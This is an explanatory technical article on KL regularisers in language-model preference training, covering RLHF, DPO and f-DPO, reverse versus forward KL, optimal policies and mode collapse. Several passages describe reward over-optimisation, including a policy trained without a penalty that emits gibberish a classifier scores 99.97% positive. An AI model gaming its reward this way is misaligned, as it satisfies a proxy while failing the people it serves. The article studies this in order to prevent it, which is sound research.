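# KL regularisers in preference training: how their direction and placement affect model behaviour

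## What does a KL regulariser do in preference training?

A Kullback-Leibler (KL) regulariser is a term in a language model's training objective that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a second, fixed model. Developers use it mostly in preference training, when a model that already writes fluent text learns which responses people prefer. It is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so swapping the distributions usually changes its value.

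The policy, π_θ, is the model being trained. It assigns a probability π_θ(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is a fixed model, usually a copy of the policy from before preference training began. In most pipelines, that copy has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example responses.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

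To create preference data, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The winner is the chosen response, y_w, and the loser is the rejected response, y_l. Annotators compare responses instead of scoring them because people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) found. Comparisons are noisy too. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) collected about 64,000 comparisons of summaries, and the researchers themselves agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

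A reward model turns these choices into a number r(x, y) for any prompt and response. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that an annotator prefers y_w to y_l is

σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A response whose reward is one point higher than another's has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point gap raises that to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. Direct preference optimisation, described below, depends on this.

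### The RLHF objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to score well on the reward model. The standard objective, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ),

where the average runs over prompts from a dataset and responses that the policy itself generates. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference. At β = 0 only the reward counts, and at a very large β the policy hardly moves.

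The KL term is itself an average over the policy's own responses, of the quantity log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). A training program can therefore charge each sampled response separately, which is how Stiennon and colleagues wrote their reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

A response that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference pays β × 0.69. One that has become a hundred times as likely pays β × 4.6. (With natural logarithms the unit of KL is the nat.)

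Some developers fix β and others fix the amount of drift. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore used a controller that raised β when the measured KL was above a target and lowered it when the KL was below. The target was 10 nats for the positive-sentiment task and 6 nats for the vivid-description task.

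### Why the penalty is there

The effect of a KL regulariser is clearest when it is removed. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages from novels, using a classifier's score for how positive the text was as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the policy produced the same string of gibberish after each of the three passages they print, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive.

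One might suspect that the policy merely lacked variety. The KL term does contain an incentive for variety, since it splits into two parts:

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = −(entropy of π_θ) − E[ log π_ref(y|x) ].

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are. Ziegler and colleagues repeated the unpenalised run with a bonus for entropy alone. The outputs varied a little more, but they were still gibberish with the same near-perfect score. An entropy bonus therefore could not replace the other part of the KL term, which favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability.

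This failure is an extreme case of reward over-optimisation, in which, past some point, responses get worse as their reward model scores rise. A reward model learns from a limited set of texts, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from them. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies with penalties of different strengths and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse while the predicted preference kept rising, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

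Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put a curve to this. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for the human, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. With d for the square root of KL(π_θ‖π_ref), the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

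with a and b fitted to the data. The curve rises, peaks and falls, and larger proxy models put the decline off.

The same experiments are also the best reason to doubt that the penalty does more than limit how far the policy moves. When Gao and colleagues varied β, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The penalty made training settle at a lower KL on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as stopping the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, and they caution against comparing KL across methods. Picking the best of n samples by reward has a known divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, and reinforcement learning reached a similar reward only at a much higher KL.

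How much drift is safe should depend on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives this relationship for a simplified setting in which the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this form closely (R² of 97% to 99%). The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the dataset size, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons.

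A separate argument for the penalty would hold even if the reward model were perfect. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that pure reward maximisation has a degenerate solution, in which the policy puts all of its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Such a policy would write the same poem every time it was given the same request for one about the sea, which few people want even if the poem is good. Mode collapse is this kind of concentration on one or a few kinds of response when several good ones exist.

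The KL penalty is a limited safeguard. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that it does not cure reward misspecification when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but still occur often enough to defeat the penalty. The case for the penalty is also weaker when rewards are verifiable, meaning that they come from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert describes such rewards as much less prone to over-optimisation, and many recipes that use them omit the KL term. Evidence from that setting does not necessarily apply to preference training, where the reward is a fallible model of people's choices.

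### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs a reward model and a loop that keeps sampling from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without either. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, and rearranging it expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term is impractical to compute, because it involves a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both members of a preference pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, averaged over the pairs in the dataset:

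L_DPO = −log σ( β · log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The quantity inside σ rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a larger weight when the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

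The KL constraint enters this loss only implicitly, through the reference model in the two ratios (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). The equivalence with RLHF holds for the ideal solution, but a finite set of preference pairs determines only a small part of the policy's behaviour. Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO and related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and found that the curve described how win rates changed with KL better than a quadratic did.

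### Two directions of divergence

Because the divergence is asymmetric, "stay close to the reference" can mean two things.

The RLHF objective above uses reverse KL, KL(π_θ‖π_ref), which is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over responses drawn from the policy. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ), is the average of log(π_ref/π_θ) over responses drawn from the reference.

Take a prompt with two good answers, to each of which the reference gives a probability of 0.5. Training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. Then

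reverse KL = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats,

forward KL = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

The two are still of similar size. They part company as the policy abandons the less favoured answer.

| Policy's probabilities for the two answers | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
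| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.999999 and 0.000001 | 0.69 | 6.21 |

In this example, reverse KL cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. It weights each log-ratio by the policy's probability, so an answer that the policy has stopped giving contributes almost nothing. Forward KL keeps the reference's weight of 0.5 on that answer and grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving it approaches zero. With β = 0.1, the reverse KL penalty for permanently dropping one of the two answers is 0.07 points of reward. The penalty is smaller for rarer answers. If the policy drops an answer that the reference gave 5% of the time and redistributes its probability proportionally among the rest, the reverse KL is 0.05 nats before multiplying by β.

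Reverse KL penalises a policy more heavily than forward KL does for favouring answers that the reference rarely gives. If the reference gives an answer a probability of 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.5, reverse KL is 2.76 nats and forward KL is 0.69. This explains why reverse KL suits the regulariser's original purpose of keeping the policy away from strange text that the reward model overrates. It also explains why reverse KL offers little protection to good answers that go unrewarded. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, makes the same point about the reverse penalty and tracks forward KL alongside it to detect lost coverage.

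Reverse KL is usually called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". These labels describe the table fairly well, but *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that they mislead once a reward is present, because the regulariser also helps determine the distribution that training moves the policy towards.

The literature uses "reverse KL" and "forward KL" in more than one way. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses them for the penalty and also for the distance between the policy and a training target. In the second sense, supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL to the data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in most early RLHF work, adds another divergence, between the policy and a recent version of itself, to keep each update small. Below, reverse and forward KL always refer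 to the policy and the reference model.

### Four choices in the design of a penalty

A developer first has to choose the direction of the KL penalty. Reverse KL to the reference model is the default, and Lambert's textbook describes it as the most popular form in RLHF implementations as of 2026. The RLHF objective does not require reverse KL, however. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses forward KL in the same objective, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, developed versions of DPO that use forward KL and several other divergences.

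A developer must also decide whether to measure drift per token or over whole responses. A token is the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small shifts add up. If every token of a 200-token response is 2% more likely under the policy than under the reference, the log-ratio is only 0.02 per token but 4.0 for the response, which is about 52 times as likely. Unlike a limit on the average per token, a limit on the sum allows less drift per token as responses get longer.

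The KL term can go in the reward or in the loss. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), was trained with a per-token KL penalty in the reward, so the penalty reached the policy by the same route as the reward model's score. A KL term in the loss is instead differentiated directly. With some formulas for estimating KL from samples, the two placements produce different gradients, even though they look interchangeable on paper.

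The remaining choice is which outputs to use when measuring the divergence. RLHF uses on-policy samples, which the current policy has just generated, so the penalty applies to the responses the policy produces as it changes. DPO uses the chosen and rejected responses in a fixed dataset, and its loss depends only on the difference between their log ratios. In the DPO example above, the chosen response doubled in probability and the rejected one halved. The loss would have been the same if the chosen response had fallen to half its original probability and the rejected one to an eighth. The lost probability would then have moved to responses outside the pair, which the loss does not measure.

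### Measures of behaviour

Experiments on these choices report a handful of quantities.

Entropy is the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over the policy's own outputs, and papers often compute it per token. In the two-answer example, entropy is 0.69 nats when the answers are equally likely, 0.33 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.008 when they are 0.999 and 0.001. A sharp fall early in training is a common warning sign. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty. Entropy dropped from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy then levelled off.

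Distinct-n and self-BLEU measure variety in the text itself. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs divided by the total number of such sequences, so higher values mean more variety. Self-BLEU scores each output by its word overlap with the other outputs for the same prompt and averages the scores, so higher values mean less variety. Both metrics compare only surface wording, so ten paraphrases of one idea can look diverse on either.

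Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task with a checkable answer is correct. It can distinguish models that score the same on a single attempt. A model that solves every problem half of the time and a model that always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how pass@1 often improves during training with verifiable rewards while pass@k gets worse.

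Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Evaluators group answers by the probability the model gave them, then compare that probability with the share of answers in the group that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gives a group of answers 80% probability and 60% of them are right, that group has a gap of 0.2. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

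Refusal rate is the share of prompts in a test set that a model declines to answer. A high rate is desirable for harmful requests but not for harmless ones, so a rate measured on only one kind of prompt cannot distinguish a careful model from one that refuses everything.

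## Which policy does each direction of KL ask for?

In either direction of KL, exactly one policy maximises the KL-penalised objective. Training would reach that policy if the model could represent any distribution over responses and the optimiser never got stuck. Neither condition holds in practice, but deriving the optimal policy helps separate the effects of the objective from those of imperfect training. The formulas below omit the prompt, so r(y) is the reward for response y to a fixed prompt.

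### The optimum under reverse KL

With the averages written out as sums over all possible responses, the standard RLHF objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Both sums weight each response by π(y), so they can be merged. Taking −β outside and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

The quantity in square brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, Z, makes it one:

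π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, so maximising J means minimising KL(π‖π*), which is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then normalised. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the reference as a prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence, which makes π* the posterior. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same for preference and verifiable rewards. However, algorithms such as PPO only approximate the objective behind it.

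The penalty in the original objective, KL(π‖π_ref), measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The rewritten objective instead contains KL(π‖π*), which measures how far the policy is from a target π* that the reward, the reference and β determine before training begins.

### The optimum under forward KL

With the penalty reversed, the objective is

J_fwd(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π_ref(y) · log( π_ref(y) / π(y) ).

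The two sums now have different weights and no longer merge. Instead, consider shifting a sliver of probability from one response to another. Extra probability on y raises the objective at the rate r(y) + β · π_ref(y)/π(y). At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise a further shift would still help. Writing Λ for the common rate and solving for π(y) gives

π*_fwd(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)).

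Λ must be larger than the highest reward to keep the probabilities positive, and only one such value makes them sum to 1. That value has no general formula, which is why *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* calls the solution implicit. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) had already found the same expression in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, while studying DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. AlphaZero's hand-made rule for exploring moves approximates this expression.

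Unlike the reverse case, J_fwd is not equivalent to a KL to a fixed target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues prove, in an earlier version of the paper that questioned the "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" labels above, that no fixed h makes J_fwd equivalent to the forward KL, KL(h‖π), except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), argues that intuitions from the reverse case do not carry over.

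The gradient shows why. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives it for a penalty towards an earlier version of the policy, and with a frozen reference it reads

∇J_fwd = Σ [ π(y) · r(y) + β · π_ref(y) ] · ∇log π(y).

Minimising KL(h‖π) for a fixed h amounts to supervised fine-tuning on samples from h. The update has the same form, with h(y) replacing the expression in square brackets. Here that expression contains π(y), so the "training data" change whenever the policy does. If the reward is zero everywhere, the π(y) term vanishes and only supervised training on the reference model's outputs remains.

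This does not make J_fwd a bad objective. It has a well-defined best policy, but one has to calculate what that policy looks like.

### Three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A and B are good and each earn a reward of 1. C is bad and earns 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and β is 0.1.

Reverse KL multiplies the reference probability of each good answer by exp(10), about 22,026, and that of the bad answer by 1. The resulting weights are 13,216, 2,203 and 0.3, which sum to 15,419. Under forward KL, the probabilities sum to 1 when Λ is 1.072, which makes them 0.06/0.072, 0.01/0.072 and 0.03/1.072. The table adds a stronger and a weaker penalty for comparison.

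| β | Direction | A (good, reference 0.6) | B (good, reference 0.1) | C (bad, reference 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse | 0.740 | 0.123 | 0.136 |
| 1 | Forward | 0.717 | 0.120 | 0.163 |
| 0.1 | Reverse | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | Forward | 0.833 | 0.139 | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | Reverse | 0.857 | 0.143 | about 10^(−44) |
| 0.01 | Forward | 0.855 | 0.142 | 0.003 |

A is six times as likely as B in every row, as in the reference model. Switching to forward KL doesn't make B, the rarer good answer, any more likely. It mainly preserves C, the bad answer. At β = 0.1, the ideal forward-KL policy still gives C about once in 36 attempts, compared with once in 50,000 under reverse KL.

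When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Λ in the formula is at most 1 + β, so the forward optimum gives every answer at least β/(1 + β) of its reference probability. At β = 0.1, that is one eleventh. The same minimum fraction applies to unusual but correct answers and to wrong ones.

### Equal and unequal rewards

The normalising constant Z cancels when one optimal probability is divided by another. Under reverse KL this leaves the formula on which GX-Chen and colleagues base most of their analysis:

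log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β.

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the ideal policy keeps the reference model's ratio at any β. The same holds under forward KL, because the two denominators Λ − r are identical. Such ties are usual with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1. If the reference model produces one valid proof 99 times as often as another, so does the ideal policy, and weakening the penalty neither reduces nor increases this imbalance.

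If the rewards differ, β matters a great deal. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards are 0.1 apart. With reverse KL and β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the better answer becomes e^100 times as likely, or about 2.7 × 10^43, so the policy almost never produces the other. Forward KL also concentrates the policy, but much less. If these are the only two answers, the ratio is about 200 to 1.

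Preference training is normally in this second situation, because reward models produce real numbers and rarely give ties. Recall that under the Bradley-Terry model a one-point gap in reward means that annotators prefer the better response 73% of the time. Suppose two such responses are the only options and the reference gives them equal probability:

- With reverse KL and β = 1, the ideal policy gives the better one 2.7 times as often, which matches the annotators' odds.
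- With reverse KL and β = 0.1, it gives the better one 22,000 times as often.
- With forward KL and β = 0.1, it gives the better one 20 times as often.

So a response that more than a quarter of annotators would have picked gets almost no probability under reverse KL at an ordinary setting of β. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on β and on the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities, and only secondarily on the direction of the KL. This is clearly right when rewards are tied, but it needs qualifying for the graded scores of a reward model, where the two directions can differ by a factor of a thousand or more at the same β.

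When one answer has the higher reward and the other the higher reference probability, some value of β makes them equally likely. Setting the left-hand side of the ratio formula to zero gives

β = ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) / ( log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) ).

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the more familiar answer had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the rarer one had 1.0 and −5.95. The formula gives a crossover at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the simulated policy favoured the familiar answer at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10. One can also hold β fixed and change the reward. In the three-answer example, an extra 0.18 points for B would make it as likely as A under reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting rewards on this principle to remedy lost diversity.

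### Overrated text under forward KL

Forward KL has a weakness that does not appear in the three-answer example. It weights each log-ratio by the reference model's probability, so it adds no penalty for a response that the reference would never give. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if such a response has a higher reward than all others, the optimal policy under forward KL can give it a large share of the probability. Reverse KL prevents this because its penalty would be infinite.

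Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities lead to nearly the same result. Suppose that every ordinary response has a reward of 1, and that a reward model mistakenly gives 2 to a string of gibberish whose reference probability is 10^(−12). At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under reverse KL gives the gibberish a probability of about 2 × 10^(−8). Under forward KL, Λ has to exceed 2, so the ordinary responses together get at most 0.1/(2 − 1), or 10%, and the gibberish gets at least 90%.

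Training learns only from the responses it samples, and it might never sample that string. If it did, the objective would favour continuing to produce it. The reward model would have to overrate the string by about 2.8 points under reverse KL, compared with 0.2 under forward KL, before the string made up half of the ideal policy's output. This weakness of forward KL is serious in preference training, where the penalty exists largely to guard against such errors.

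*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives a formula that accounts for both the leniency towards C and the enthusiasm for gibberish. Forward KL with reward r has the same optimum as reverse KL with the transformed reward

r̃ = −β · log(Λ − r) + a constant.

This transformation keeps rewards in the same order but compresses differences at the bottom of the scale and stretches those at the top. The one-point gap between good and bad in the three-answer example shrinks to 0.27 points, while the one-point gap at the top in the gibberish example grows to about 3. At their optima, choosing between the two directions is therefore equivalent to choosing a reward scale. Using this equivalence requires knowing Λ, which changes with the prompt, so it is more useful for understanding the penalty than for implementing it.

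### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states the rule that reverse KL is mode-seeking and forward KL is mass-covering, citing a textbook by Bishop and work by Minka on a wider family of divergences. Both accounts are about fitting a simple distribution to a complicated target. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026), a paper on training small models to imitate larger ones, illustrates the rule with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can have only one.

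Suppose we fit a single bell curve to a target that is an equal mixture of two, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Minimising KL(target‖fit) produces a curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2. It covers both peaks but is highest between them, where the target has almost no probability. Minimising KL(fit‖target) instead produces a curve that covers one peak and misses the other.

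Both results are compromises because the fitted distribution cannot have two peaks. If it could, both divergences would reach zero when it matched the target. GX-Chen and colleagues confirm this in a simulation with a distribution that can take any shape. *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise notes that the two directions have the same solution when a policy stores a separate probability for every action, but can behave differently when a neural network approximates those probabilities.

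The rule therefore describes how a model approximates a target it cannot match exactly. A KL penalty is measured against the reference model. The policy matches that model exactly at the start of training, and training then moves it away by design. Applying the rule to the penalty confuses the two divergences in the rewritten objective.

Stronger versions of the rule are wrong. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on aligning diffusion models, states that under reverse KL a policy can collapse to a single mode without penalty. An abandoned answer contributes zero to the sum, but its probability moves to other answers, which then contribute more. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, moving all of the probability to A lowers the objective by 0.015, a penalty small enough for a noisy optimiser to overlook.

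*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the opposite error. It argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimal policy gives every action a non-zero probability. That premise is true whenever the reference model also gives every action a non-zero probability, but it doesn't rule out mode collapse. A non-zero probability can be as small as 10^(−44), which is too small for the answer ever to be sampled in practice.

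### Can a language model reach its target?

Whether the rule applies to language models depends on whether they can represent π*. GX-Chen and colleagues treat foundation models as flexible distributions, for which the rule need not hold. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) studies rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. He uses the same formulas but doubts that real models are flexible enough to represent π*.

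With such rewards and no KL penalty, every policy that produces only valid outputs gets the same perfect score, whether it uses one answer or thousands. A reverse KL penalty breaks the tie by favouring policies closer to the reference. As β approaches zero, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with invalid outputs removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Of all fully valid policies, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the reference. In the three-answer example, its probabilities are 0.857, 0.143 and 0.

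For any larger β, the share of valid outputs in the target depends on how good the reference model is. A target with 90% valid outputs requires a β of 0.23 if 10% of the reference model's outputs are valid, and 0.45 if half are. Two training runs with the same β can therefore have quite different targets, which makes them harder to compare.

Matching the filtered model is hard for a language model because it must weight each possible next token by the chance that the reference model would go on to finish with a valid answer. For a long proof, it must predict early on which approaches will succeed. Memorising one valid answer is far easier. Dymetman cites earlier work showing that, for some simple validity checks, no standard autoregressive model can reproduce the filtered distribution.

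His toy experiment makes the problem visible. The outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. That makes 9 of the 27 sequences valid, and the reference model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token by looking only at the one before it. When it writes the last token it can no longer see the first, so it cannot represent the filtered model. Dymetman trained it under reverse KL at several values of β:

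| β | Entropy (nats) | Most common outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. At small β, the policy's outputs were nearly always valid but had lost almost all their variety. This pattern held for eight randomly generated reference models.

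Dymetman then fitted the same bigram model by minimising KL(filtered model‖policy), which rewards coverage. The resulting policy stayed much closer to the filtered model, but only 39% of its outputs were valid, barely more than the reference model's. The two fits show the textbook contrast between mode-seeking and mass-covering in a model that cannot match its target, and neither result is attractive.

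The restriction to bigrams explains only part of the table. A fully valid bigram model can use up to three sequences, for instance by always copying the previous token, which lets it produce 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's own proportions. That policy is just as valid as one that only writes 000, and it has a smaller KL from the reference, so it scores higher on the objective being trained. The final collapse from three sequences to one must therefore come from the optimiser. Dymetman reports a similar collapse under gradient ascent at small β, even with a model that can represent the target exactly. Starting from a solution found at moderate β greatly reduced the problem. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise argues that weak regularisation does not fully explain collapse among equally good outcomes, and traces the collapse to how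 probabilities evolve when training maximises expected reward.

Large language models can condition on every earlier token, so this obstacle does not affect them, but there is good reason to think that they still miss their targets. With binary rewards, the ideal policy is at least as likely as the reference to solve any problem, so its pass@k cannot be lower for any k. Yet Dymetman cites several studies in which the trained model's pass@k fell below the base model's for large k. Those policies cannot have reached the optimum on the problems where they got worse. It is harder to tell whether the cause was limited flexibility, faulty optimisation or poor generalisation from the training problems.

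If models do miss their targets, the choice of divergence matters. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) keeps the filtered model as the target and varies the divergence from KL(policy‖target) to KL(target‖policy). According to co-author Dymetman, moving towards KL(target‖policy) increased diversity but reduced precision somewhat. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes collapse to KL(policy‖target) and recommends KL(target‖policy), which it approximates within groups of sampled responses.

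In both papers, "forward KL" means KL(target‖policy), which differs from a forward KL penalty towards the reference model. Switching to that penalty in Dymetman's experiment would not help the bigram model. When β is small enough, the reward dominates J_fwd too, so nearly all outputs must be valid, and no bigram model can achieve that with more than three sequences.

This evidence about missed targets all comes from binary rewards, and Dymetman leaves continuous rewards to future work. In preference training, the target itself can be extremely concentrated, as in the example of the one-point gap at β = 0.1, so a policy that loses variety may have either missed its target or reached it.

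## What changes when direct preference optimisation uses another divergence?

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss for reverse KL only. Wang and colleagues extended the derivation to a family of divergences and called the result f-DPO. In f-DPO, switching from reverse to forward KL means changing one function in the training code. The switch changes both the target policy and how soon the model stops learning from a preference pair, and experiments so far have not clearly separated these effects.

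### Deriving f-DPO

Write u(y) for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), which is 1 where the policy agrees with the reference. An f-divergence averages some function f of this ratio over the reference model's responses:

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · f(u(y)).

The function f is convex and f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when the two models are identical. Each choice of f gives a different divergence, and the loss uses the derivative f′.

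| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u · log u | log u + 1 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u |
| Jensen-Shannon | u · log u − (u + 1) · log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. The α-divergences lie between the two KLs, approaching reverse KL as α goes to 0 and forward KL as α goes to 1.

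The best policy maximises Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · D_f(π, π_ref), subject to the probabilities summing to 1 and none of them being negative. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier, λ for the sum and μ(y) ≥ 0 for the probability of response y. At the optimum, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions (the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems) require

r(y) − β · f′(u(y)) − λ + μ(y) = 0 and μ(y) · π(y) = 0.

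By the right-hand condition, μ(y) can be non-zero only for a response that the policy never gives. With the divergences in the table there are no such responses, as long as the reference gives every response some probability. As u approaches zero, f′(u) falls to minus infinity, so returning a sliver of probability to an abandoned response would raise the objective at an unlimited rate. Hence μ(y) is zero everywhere and

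r(y) = β · f′(u(y)) + λ.

The constant λ is the same for both members of a preference pair, so it cancels, just as the normalising constant did in DPO. This leaves the f-DPO loss,

L = −log σ( β · f′(u_w) − β · f′(u_l) ),

where u_w and u_l are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses.

Wang and colleagues first tried a more obvious approach, putting a normalising constant Z inside f′ to give β · f′(Z · u). This works for reverse KL because the logarithm turns Z into a separate term that cancels, but for other divergences Z stays in the loss and takes a lot of computation to estimate. The multipliers avoid this problem because λ is subtracted from the reward.

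Dropping constants that cancel, the losses are

- reverse KL (ordinary DPO): −log σ( β · log u_w − β · log u_l )
- forward KL: −log σ( β/u_l − β/u_w )
- Jensen-Shannon: −log σ( β · log[ u_w/(1 + u_w) ] − β · log[ u_l/(1 + u_l) ] )

For forward KL, solving r = λ − β/u for π gives π = β · π_ref/(λ − r). This is the optimal policy derived earlier, with λ in place of Λ.

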